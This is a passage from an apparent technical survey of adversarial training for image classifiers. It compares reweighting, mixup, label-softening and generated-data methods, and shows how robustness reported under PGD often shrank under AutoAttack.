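In *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2021) argue for unequal weights on grounds other than capacity, because an attacker who can see which images are vulnerable may attack those more often. They weight each image by e^(−α·PM), where α is a positive constant. Under an attack that favours vulnerable images, their method reached 23.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.78% for standard adversarial training. Under the usual uniform attack, the figures were 54.10% and 53.38%. Their argument changes the threat model, so anyone who accepts it should also evaluate defences with a non-uniform attack.

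*Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) sets the weights by optimisation instead of a hand-made formula, training the network against the worst choice of weights as well as the worst perturbations. It reports a gain of 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, mostly on vulnerable images, but measures this under PGD, the attack under which GAIRAT also looked good. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) finds that earlier weighting schemes give little robustness against stronger attacks, and bases its own weights on how vulnerable each clean image is. It reports better robustness without the usual drop under those attacks.

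### Enlarging margins without neglecting easy images

Kanai and colleagues concluded that training should press harder on difficult images without relaxing on easy ones. Their method, switching one-vs-the-rest loss (SOVR), keeps ordinary cross-entropy for the easy images in each minibatch. For the images with the smallest logit margins, 40% of the minibatch in their ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, it uses

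$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}}=\log\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\ne y}\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a wrong class with a positive score adds to the loss even when the correct class scores higher. For the scores (3, 2, 0), where the first class is correct, the loss is 2.87, compared with 0.35 for cross-entropy. In a simplified model where training moves the scores directly, the team proved that the new loss eventually produces margins twice as large as weighted cross-entropy does, whatever the weights. In training on CIFAR-10, the margins were 1.87 times as large.

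Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three training runs, was:

| Dataset and network | Standard | GAIRAT | TRADES | SOVR | SOVR with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 37.7% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 51.9% | 41.8% | 52.9% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 37.6% | 49.4% | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7% | 19.8% | 23.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% |

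SOVR beats standard adversarial training in every row, though by less than three points. It is about level with TRADES. Using the new loss on all images gave larger margins but lower test robustness, because the network overfitted. Applying the loss to only some images therefore helps, provided that the rest keep their full cross-entropy.

Fakorede and colleagues instead enlarge margins in probability. Their regulariser encourages a wide spread between the probability of the correct class and those of the others, measured much like a standard deviation. They apply it only to images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, because on a misclassified image, training could widen the spread by making the correct class even less likely. They report that adding the term to standard adversarial training or TRADES improves robustness under AutoAttack.

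### How to test a weighting scheme

The most useful check compares a scheme's gain under PGD with its gain under AutoAttack, using the same network and a well-tuned baseline. The ResNet-18 results of Wang, Liu and colleagues give these changes, in percentage points:

| Method | Baseline | Change under PGD | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | Standard | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| GAIRAT | Standard | +5.9 | −11.6 |
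| MAIL-AT | Standard | +6.3 | −0.7 |
| MAIL-TRADES | TRADES | +1.0 | +2.5 |

The two methods with the largest gains under PGD both lost robustness under AutoAttack. PGD gains are therefore no basis for choosing among weighting schemes, even when the attack runs for hundreds of steps.

Accuracy on the images that received little weight can show where robust accuracy was lost. A practitioner can train a baseline with standard adversarial training, use it to compute the weight that the scheme would give each validation image, and group the images by weight. The groups should stay fixed, because the weights change with the network. Running AutoAttack on the baseline and on the network trained with weighting gives the change in robust accuracy for each group. Low-weight images are often the majority, so small losses on them can outweigh large gains elsewhere. If they make up three quarters of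 the set, a three-point loss on them and a six-point gain on the rest lower overall robust accuracy by 0.75 points.

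## Changing the adversarial examples: mixing, softened labels and feature-space attacks

Standard adversarial training pairs the image that the attack returns with the original label, at full certainty. Before the weight update, several methods instead average perturbed images with one another, make the label less certain, or choose perturbations that disturb the network's features rather than raise its loss. The general algorithm of Zhao and colleagues allows such changes by giving the attack one label and the weight update another. In their original tests, most of these methods raised clean accuracy by several points. Most also appeared to improve robust accuracy by a large margin, but those gains disappeared where researchers later ran AutoAttack.

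### Interpolated adversarial training

Mixup, a technique from ordinary training, averages two images pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion. An image made of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, used mixup twice in each update. Their method (IAT) mixes pairs of clean images, attacks the unmixed images with PGD, and then mixes pairs of the perturbed images x′:

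$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j),\tilde y\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\lambda x'_i+(1-\lambda)x'_j),\tilde y\big),\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A second version averages the features in a randomly chosen layer instead of the pixels.

IAT was meant to recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network had 95.57% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.68% after adversarial training on equal parts clean and perturbed images. IAT raised clean accuracy to 93.55% and left accuracy under 20-step PGD almost unchanged, at 45.11% compared with 45.13% for adversarial training.

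Lamb and colleagues suggest that mixing helps because it creates new training images and makes the network keep less incidental detail. To test the second idea, they froze each trained network and trained a small classifier to predict 10,000 random labels from its features, which is easier when the features keep more detail. The classifier reached 92% accuracy on features from ordinary training, 97% after adversarial training and only 71% after IAT with feature mixing.

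They also proved that the loss on mixed perturbed images is approximately an upper bound on the adversarial loss with a further perturbation added, so mixing should not weaken the defence. However, the proof assumes that the network already classifies every perturbed training image correctly. The experiments behind GAIRAT showed that networks under standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 misclassify many of these images.

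Some of the original results already hinted at a weaker defence. On SVHN, IAT with pixel mixing beat adversarial training by 1.2 points under seven PGD steps but trailed it by 4.9 points under 20. The version with feature mixing kept a small lead. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, retrained IAT on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack:

| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
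|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
| ResNet-18, half clean and half perturbed | 87.34% | 44.51% | 40.06% |
| ResNet-18, IAT | 83.70% | 40.83% | 35.13% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 87.32% | 49.01% | 46.11% |
| Wide ResNet, half clean and half perturbed | 89.27% | 48.95% | 44.81% |
| Wide ResNet, IAT | 88.04% | 48.85% | 42.23% |

The half-and-half rows are the fair comparison because IAT also trains on both clean and adversarial images. Mixing lowered robust accuracy by 4.9 points on the smaller network and 2.6 on the larger one. 20-step PGD would have shown almost none of the drop on the larger network.

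IAT's clean accuracy also fell below that of the half-and-half networks, which contradicts the original result. Wang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they trained for 120 epochs rather than the 200 Lamb and colleagues used, so settings that don't suit mixing may explain part of the deficit. IAT did better under the l2 norm, where the wide network kept 59.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.46% for half-and-half training.

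### Adversarial vertex mixup

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, mixed each image with an exaggerated version of its own perturbation. After PGD finds δ, the method multiplies it by a factor γ to reach a point called the adversarial vertex. It then picks a random point on the line between the vertex and the clean image and mixes the labels to match:

$$\hat x=a\,x+(1-a)(x+\gamma\delta),\qquad \hat y=a\,\phi(y,\lambda_1)+(1-a)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2)$$

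The mixing weight a is random between 0 and 1. The softened label φ(y, λ) gives the correct class probability λ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used γ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. With these λ values, the clean image keeps its usual label, and the vertex's label gives each of the ten classes probability 0.1.

In the two-pixel example, the attack gives δ = (−0.1, 0.1), so the vertex, at twice the budget, is (0.3, 0.4). With two classes, an even label at the vertex is 0.5/0.5. The halfway point is (0.4, 0.3), the same image standard adversarial training would use, but its label is now 0.75/0.25. The image's score is 0.5, and the loss is 0.75 × 0.474 + 0.25 × 0.974 = 0.599.

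The softer label also limits how far training raises the score. With a label of 1, a higher score always lowers the loss, but with 0.75/0.25 the loss is lowest at a score of log 3, or about 1.10, where the predicted probability is exactly 0.75. The gradient at the current score is also about a third as large, at −0.128 instead of −0.378. Along the line, the target probability falls steadily as the perturbation grows, reaching 0.5 only at twice the budget.

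The justification for softer labels comes from a simplified model of overfitting. In a small training sample, some weak features look fully reliable by chance, while others look as weak as they are. Lee and colleagues showed that adversarial training drives the weights of the second group to zero, although the best classifier for new data would give them small positive weights. With ten weak features, two of which look reliable by chance, it would give each of the other eight a weight of 0.08. Softer labels are meant to stop training before those weights reach zero.

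On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, the results depended on the attack's loss. The margin attack below, which papers often call the CW attack, is PGD applied to the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Margin attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| Standard with softened labels (0.8 for the correct class) | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
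| Vertex mixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |

Switching to the margin attack cut vertex mixup's lead over standard training from 11.9 points to 6.3. Lee and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern on CIFAR-100. They warned that the method may not withstand types of attack not used in training, because a network trained on straight lines between points generalises narrowly.

### Bilateral adversarial training

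Bilateral adversarial training perturbs the label as well as the image. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, start from a random point x⁰ inside the budget and take one step towards the wrong class that the network finds most probable, written m:

$$x'=\Pi\big(x^0-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(f(x^0),m))\big)$$

The label keeps probability 1 − ε_y on the correct class and spreads ε_y over the n − 1 wrong classes. If v_k = −log p_k for each wrong class, v_min is the smallest of these values and v̄ their average, then

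$$y'_k=\frac{\varepsilon_y}{n-1}\cdot\frac{v_k-v_{\min}+\eta}{\bar v-v_{\min}+\eta}$$

The constant η is small, such as 0.01. The classes to which the network assigns the lowest probability get the largest shares, because they raise the loss most. The rule sets ε_y to the largest value that keeps the correct class at least nine times as probable as any other.

For the three-class scores (3, 2, 0), with the first class correct, the new label is about (0.900, 0.0005, 0.100). Nearly all the probability taken from the correct class goes to the third class, which had the lowest score. The new label raises the loss from 0.349 to 0.649 before the image is perturbed. If all wrong classes are equally likely, the rule reduces to ordinary label smoothing. With ten classes, the correct class then gets 0.5 and each of the others gets 0.056.

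The softer label accounted for much of the measured gain. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the perturbed images with ordinary labels had 43.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and label smoothing alone raised this to 53.3%. The full label rule gave 55.3%.

Networks trained at 4/255 did better at the test budget of 8/255 than networks trained at 8/255. After long training, their accuracies under a 200-step margin attack were 60.3% and 53.6%, respectively. A network not trained on the larger perturbations has no obvious reason to resist them better, so the result needed checking with a different kind of attack.

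### Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation

The same two researchers then removed the label from the attack in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019). The attack perturbs a whole minibatch to move its features away from those of the clean images. One motive was to avoid label leaking, in which a perturbation computed from the correct label reveals that label, and the network learns to classify by the perturbation instead of the image.

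It measures how far they have moved by optimal transport, the lowest total cost of matching one set of points to another. The cost of matching clean image i to perturbed image j is one minus the cosine similarity of their features, for which the method uses the network's outputs just before softmax:

$$D=\min_T\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c_{ij},\qquad c_{ij}=1-\cos\big(f(x_i),f(x'_j)\big)$$

The entries of T are non-negative, and each row and column sums to 1/n for a minibatch of n images. Take two images whose costs to their own perturbed copies are 0.1 and 0.3, while the crossed costs are 0.6 and 0.5. Matching each image to its own copy costs (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2, the crossed match costs 0.55, and so D = 0.2. The attack then moves all the images together to make this cheapest match more expensive:

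$$x'_i\leftarrow\Pi\big(x'_i+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'_i}D)\big)$$

Zhang and Wang took one such step from a random start, then trained with cross-entropy on the perturbed images and labels smoothed by 0.5. On CIFAR-10 their wide residual network had 90.0% clean accuracy and 70.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 85.7% and 44.9% for standard adversarial training. When they dropped the matching and paired each image only with its own copy, accuracy under the same attack fell to 57.5%.

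Adversarial interpolation, which Zhang and Xu introduced in 2020, reverses the direction of the attack. Bai and colleagues put it in the same miscellaneous group as feature scattering. It pairs each image with another from the minibatch and takes one step, from a random start, that brings the first image's features closer to its partner's. The label moves the other way. With y for the image's label, y_p for its partner's and K classes, it becomes

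$$\tilde y=(1-\varepsilon_y)\,y+\varepsilon_y\,\frac{1-y_p}{K-1}$$

A dog perturbed towards a cat therefore gets a label that spreads some probability over every class except cat.

### The figures under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein included three of these methods in their AutoAttack study, all as wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The first column of figures gives robust accuracy as originally published, under a long margin attack for the first two:

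| Method | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral training | 60.3% | 29.35% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |

The bilateral model had 92.80% clean accuracy, which matches the version trained at 4/255. All three fell below the 44.04% accuracy that standard adversarial training achieved under AutoAttack in the same study.

Lee and colleagues did not report an AutoAttack result for vertex mixup, so the 53.63% under their 20-step margin attack is only a loose upper bound on its robust accuracy. For comparison, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.18% under AutoAttack for standard adversarial training on a wide residual network of the same size.

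### Why the usual attack stalls

The likely cause is that softened labels and mixed targets flatten the loss near the data. Wang and Zhang designed their method to keep the loss gradient small, reasoning that this makes it hard for gradient-based attacks to generate adversarial examples. They had found that the gradient's squared length averaged 395.0 on an undefended network and 3.8 on an adversarially trained one.

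Label smoothing can mislead an attack in much the same way as GAIRAT, probably more through the gradient's direction than its size. A network that has learned the smoothed label exactly gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and each of the nine wrong classes 0.056, so an attack on cross-entropy pushes all nine wrong scores up equally.

A margin attack focuses on one rival class, so it should work better against these networks. With 100 steps, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss did lower feature scattering's accuracy, from 68.6% to 60.6%, but it slightly raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training, from 44.8% to 45.4%.

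Other results suggest that the attack stalled. On SVHN, feature scattering's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 52.0% when PGD went from 20 to 100 steps. Zhang and Wang also trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise instead of scattered images, keeping the smoothed labels and all other settings the same. Its accuracy was 29.9% under 20-step PGD and 18.3% under 100 steps, whereas an ordinary network's was 0%.

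Mixing without adversarial training can also make a model look more robust than it is. Lamb and colleagues found that plain mixup raised accuracy under FGSM from 43.1% to 67.4%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 0.7%. This agrees with *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020), which shows that mixup minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss but claims robustness only against single-step attacks.

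The clearest warning comes from a combination of vertex mixup and feature scattering. Lee and colleagues gave the correct class a probability of 0.5 on the clean image and varied its probability at the vertex:

| Correct-class probability at the vertex | PGD, 20 steps | Margin attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57.67% | 55.18% |
| 0.5 | 71.55% | 63.01% |
| 0.7 | 82.31% | 71.88% |

They chose 0.7 as the best setting. This label teaches the network to grow more certain of the correct class as the image moves along the training perturbation. For an attack that starts nearby, the loss may then fall in the direction that training covered. On CIFAR-100, where the chosen labels also gave the correct class more weight towards the vertex, FGSM made images slightly easier for the combined model to classify, raising its accuracy from 78.62% on clean images to 78.92%. Lee and colleagues attributed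 this to a property of vertex mixup, not to label leaking.

This evidence is circumstantial, because none of these experiments changes only the flatness of the loss and then runs AutoAttack. The bilateral training and feature scattering papers also report that transfer attacks did less damage than white-box attacks, and treat this as a sign that their defences are sound. AutoAttack's results show that this test is weak evidence of soundness.

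Stalled attacks explain why the published figures were too high, but not why these networks are less robust than networks trained with standard adversarial training. Weaker training attacks probably contribute. Bilateral training, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation all use single-step attacks during training, and the strongest published bilateral model was trained with half the perturbation budget used in testing.

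### What the extra clean accuracy costs

In Croce and Hein's tests, standard adversarial training had 87.14% clean accuracy, compared with 89.98% for feature scattering, 90.25% for adversarial interpolation and 92.80% for bilateral training. These gains are real because clean accuracy is measured without an attack. But each of the three methods classifies more images correctly overall than standard adversarial training only if an attacker alters fewer than about 28% of them.

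A simpler method is more robust than feature scattering at nearly the same clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested half-and-half training, which averages the loss on clean and perturbed images without mixing or softened labels, on a wide residual network. It reached 89.27% clean accuracy and 44.81% under AutoAttack, within a point of feature scattering on clean images and eight points better under attack. The two networks differ slightly in depth and training recipe, but this is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap. Bilateral training is still better for someone who cares mostly about clean accuracy and will accept weak protection.

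IAT's benefit is harder to judge because its clean accuracy varied widely between studies. Its original results suggest it suits small perturbations best. On a ResNet-18, it made fewer errors than adversarial training at 1/255 and 2/255, but more at 10/255.

### Softened labels under stronger tests

Softened labels can help if they reflect how difficult each image is. Uniform smoothing takes the same amount of probability from the correct class whether the photograph is clear or ambiguous, and divides it equally among the other classes, so a picture of a car is given the same probability of being a frog as of being a truck. A trained network's predictions reflect both how ambiguous an image is and which classes it resembles. In Lee and Chung's distillation experiments, students of the less certain teacher were more robust under AutoAttack, so soft targets are compatible with robustness under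 a strong test.

Self-distillation softens labels using the network's own predictions instead of a separate teacher's. Gonçalves and colleagues describe one such method, self-guided label smoothing, which responds to the finding that hard labels often lead to robust overfitting, a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training. Lee and colleagues saw a related effect with vertex mixup. Under ten-step PGD, their standard network's accuracy began to fall after about 40,000 of 80,000 training steps, while the vertex mixup network's accuracy kept rising. The same rise would appear if PGD became worse at finding adversarial examples for the network, so the result needs a test with AutoAttack before anyone relies on it.

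Pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART) changes how images are perturbed but not their labels. It estimates which regions of an image matter most to the network's prediction and gives the other pixels a smaller perturbation budget, to keep training from focusing on the background. When Wang and colleagues retrained networks with PART on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.22% for a ResNet-18 and 41.13% for a wide residual network, 3.2 and 5.0 points below standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy was also lower.

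Unlike IAT, PART showed little sign of misleading the attack. Its accuracy was less than two points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, a smaller drop than for standard training. A more likely reason for the deficit is that PART reduces the budget for some pixels, while the l∞ attacker at test time can still use the full budget on every pixel. Against an l2 attacker, whose total perturbation across all pixels is limited, PART beat standard adversarial training by 0.6 points on the smaller network and 3.2 on the larger one.

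## Changing the images before the attack: augmentation, extra data and generated data

Augmentation, extra photographs and generated images all enter the training loop at line 1. They change the image that the attack starts from, but not the attack, the loss or the weight update. They count as input changes because the network learns from images and labels that the original training set doesn't contain. On CIFAR-10, they have brought larger gains than any new loss. The best robust accuracy for a network trained without extra photographs rose from 57.14% in 2020 to 73.71% by 2024, mostly because of generated images and the larger training runs that they made worthwhile.

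### Why robustness takes more data

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier theory that the amount of data needed for robust classification grows polynomially with the number of input dimensions. To see how this need arises, suppose each image in an artificial problem has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, and each value is 0.25 times the label (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A simple classifier multiplies each training image by its label and uses the average of the results as its weights.

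With a single training image, this classifier gets over 99% of new images right because the errors in its 3,072 weights largely cancel out, but under attack those errors add up. An attacker can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁, as in the two-pixel example, and a weight that is mostly noise adds as much to the shift as any other. At ε = 0.125, the shift is about 316, which is larger than the average clean score of 192, so robust accuracy is about 2%. Training on ten images reduces the shift to about 126 and raises robust accuracy above 99%.

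### Pseudo-labelled photographs

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and, at about the same time, Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues showed that the additional images don't need human labels. The procedure of Carmon and colleagues has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as labels for a large set of unlabelled images. These are pseudo-labels.
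3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

An ordinary classifier labels the extra images because it is more accurate on clean images than a robust one. The images usually came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, so they matched the test images unusually well. Gowal and colleagues report that such data raised the robust accuracy of one large network from 57.14% to 65.87%. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found that 500,000 pseudo-labelled images also ended robust overfitting. 80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available because its creators withdrew it over offensive images.

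### Why augmentation seemed not to help

Augmentation makes new training images by altering existing ones. Most adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already pads each image, crops it at a random position and sometimes flips it. Stronger augmentation helps ordinary training a lot. Three research groups found that in adversarial training it slowed robust overfitting but did not raise robust accuracy above what stopping at the best checkpoint achieved.

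Gowal and colleagues suggest that augmented images stay too close to the originals. They compared images in the feature space of a separate network and found that 90% of mixup images had their nearest neighbour in the training set and 4% in the test set.

Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation needed weight averaging to improve robustness, which means testing the network with a running average of its weights from many training steps. Averaging works best when the networks being averaged are equally robust but make different mistakes. With padding and cropping alone, later networks are less robust and make the average worse. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area, keeps robust accuracy steady late in training. When the team compared three snapshots from one CutMix run on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that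 neither of the others made.

They trained networks with TRADES and ten attack steps, used weight averaging throughout, and tested with AutoAttack plus another targeted attack at ε = 8/255. In the names of wide residual networks (WRN), the numbers give depth and width:

| Network | Clean, pad and crop | Clean, CutMix | Robust, pad and crop | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
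| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

The smallest network lost clean accuracy, probably because it lacked the capacity to fit the harder images. Mixup gained only 0.91 points on the WRN-28-10 and worked best when the blend was close to one of the two images. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, whereas a pasted patch keeps its detail. On SVHN, CutMix added only half a point because those photographs often show several digits and a patch can bring in another.

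### How a generator trained on the same images can help

Generated images can improve robustness even when the generative model is trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Learning what clean images look like and how to label them takes less data than learning to resist attack, and 50,000 images are enough to train both a good generator and a good ordinary classifier. The generator produces new images, the classifier labels them correctly, and the robust network is trained to keep its predictions the same under small changes to those images.

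Gowal and colleagues proved that, for a network of unlimited capacity, generated images are as good as real ones under three conditions. The classifier that labels the images must be correct on every realistic image. The generator must never produce an image that is adversarial to that classifier, and it must have some chance of producing images in every region where realistic ones lie. No real system meets all three conditions. A network of limited capacity also needs the generated images to follow the real distribution closely.

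To test how little realism is needed, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million blurry images from it. Robust accuracy rose from 54.44% to 55.37%. That is a small gain when ten runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, but better generators did much more. The table gives results for a WRN-28-10 with a million images from each source. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far generated images are from real ones in a network's feature space, and lower is better:

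| Source of the extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN, an adversarial network | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2, an adversarial network | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

DDPM is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. It did better than StyleGAN2 despite a slightly worse FID. Its images were split more evenly between those near training images and those near test images, while StyleGAN2 showed slight signs of memorising the training set. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise found that, of three generators, only DDPM prevented robust overfitting.

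A network trained only on a million DDPM images reached 58.43% robust accuracy, four points more than one trained only on the 50,000 real images. The labels do not have to be perfect. When the classifier used for labelling was right on only 74.47% of test images, instead of the usual 95.68%, the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15%. With 100 million images, a WRN-70-16 reached 66.10%, slightly above the best earlier result with extra photographs.

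### Better diffusion models

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training recipe but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. People can't tell the two models' images apart, but EDM has an FID of 1.82 when it generates images for a chosen class. The chosen class serves as the label, so no separate classifier is needed. A WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million EDM images reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.25% on clean images, compared with 66.11% and 88.74% for the best network trained on DDPM images.

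They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the amount of training fixed at 400 epochs. An epoch here always means 50,000 images, whatever their source, so a larger pool of images costs no extra training time. The figures are for a WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack:

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
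| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 500,000 generated images, which were enough to eliminate overfitting. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity, but the length of training must also matter. Generated images made up 70% of each minibatch, so a 400-epoch run used only 14 million of them, counting repeats, and could not have used most of a pool of 50 million. When they trained the same architecture for longer on 20 million images, with larger minibatches, accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 had lowered the best result by more than a point.

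With a million EDM-generated images, CutMix no longer helped, because those images had already removed the overfitting that CutMix reduces. It reached 62.81%, compared with 63.35% for padding and cropping, and none of the other four augmentations tested beat that baseline.

The diffusion model's internal features can improve robustness further. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) adds a loss term that pulls the classifier's features on the perturbed image towards those of the frozen diffusion model. This increases training time on CIFAR-10 by about 4%. It raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points without generated images, but by only 0.7 points with a million of them. With 50 million, a vision transformer's robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.03%.

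Results on ImageNet are less settled because the gain from generated images depends heavily on the setup. At ε = 4/255, Gowal and colleagues added five million DDPM images and gained 0.86 points on a ResNet-152, but almost nothing on a smaller ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on other images, added four million images from a recent diffusion model, and gained 4.9 points on one architecture and 3.3 on another. Their feature term added another 2.1 and 0.7 points, respectively.

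### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, included the quality of generated images as well. They trained wide residual networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, nearly all seen only once. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. For N parameters, D training images and an FID of F, one of their three fits is

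$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss on test images with β = 5. A separate linear fit, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, converts L into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. This accuracy is usually about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and some real ones. For an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the loss are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to 0.695 and give a predicted accuracy of 73.6%. The network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, which is still higher than the 2026 result of Huang and colleagues.

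More parameters and images can shrink only the first two terms. With both unlimited, the formula gives an accuracy of about 84% at this image quality and about 90% if the generated images were perfect. A different fit by the same team has 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the upper limit nearer 87%.

The best network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs, even with unlimited perfect data. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates far from results for one family of networks on one dataset, but it suggests that scaling alone is unpromising.

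The formula is more dependable close to the range of the experiments. For example, all three fits indicated that Wang and colleagues' 70.69% network, which had 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59%.

### Attacked images that people misread too

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. They classified about 64% correctly, some 25 points below their accuracy on the clean versions. If they had classified all the remaining test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

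The team also had GPT-4 classify the images. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters, or one human with high confidence, gave the original label. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the humans chose the same wrong class as the network. Some perturbations within the 8/255 budget therefore change what the picture shows, and a classifier that keeps the original label for such a picture is robust only in a formal sense. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy would be 79.49%.

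Attacks used in training can have the same effect. In one example, ten-step PGD changed an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network was then trained to classify as a horse. This supports Pang and colleagues' argument that the right prediction can change inside the box, at least for a minority of images.

The match between the human figure of 90% and the predicted upper limit may be a coincidence. The raters were few and knew the dataset, and the attack targeted the network rather than them, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robust accuracy. People and robust networks can also make the same mistake on an attacked image of a horse and still differ on most possible images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with over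 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class, and it includes images that look like pure noise to people. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the most robust remained far from human perception.

### Choosing the settings

The share of real images in each minibatch should fall as the generator improves. A share of 80% worked best with the blurry Gaussian images. Wang and colleagues used 30% with a million EDM images and 20% with more, and Bartoldson and colleagues used one real image for every seven generated ones. A network trained on generated images alone still reached 71.7%, so the exact share matters little once the images are very good.

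The quality of generated images is worth checking before their quantity. When Wang and colleagues cut EDM from 20 sampling steps to five, FID rose from 1.82 to 35.54 and robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 57.78%. Using more than 20 steps brought no gain. Class-conditional generation gave about a point more than unconditional generation.

A million generated images are enough for a first run of a few hundred epochs. For longer runs, the pool should grow with the number of generated images used in training, which is the number of epochs times 50,000 times the generated share. At 2,000 epochs and a share of 80%, that is 80 million. A pool of 20 million would use each image about four times, which still worked well in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

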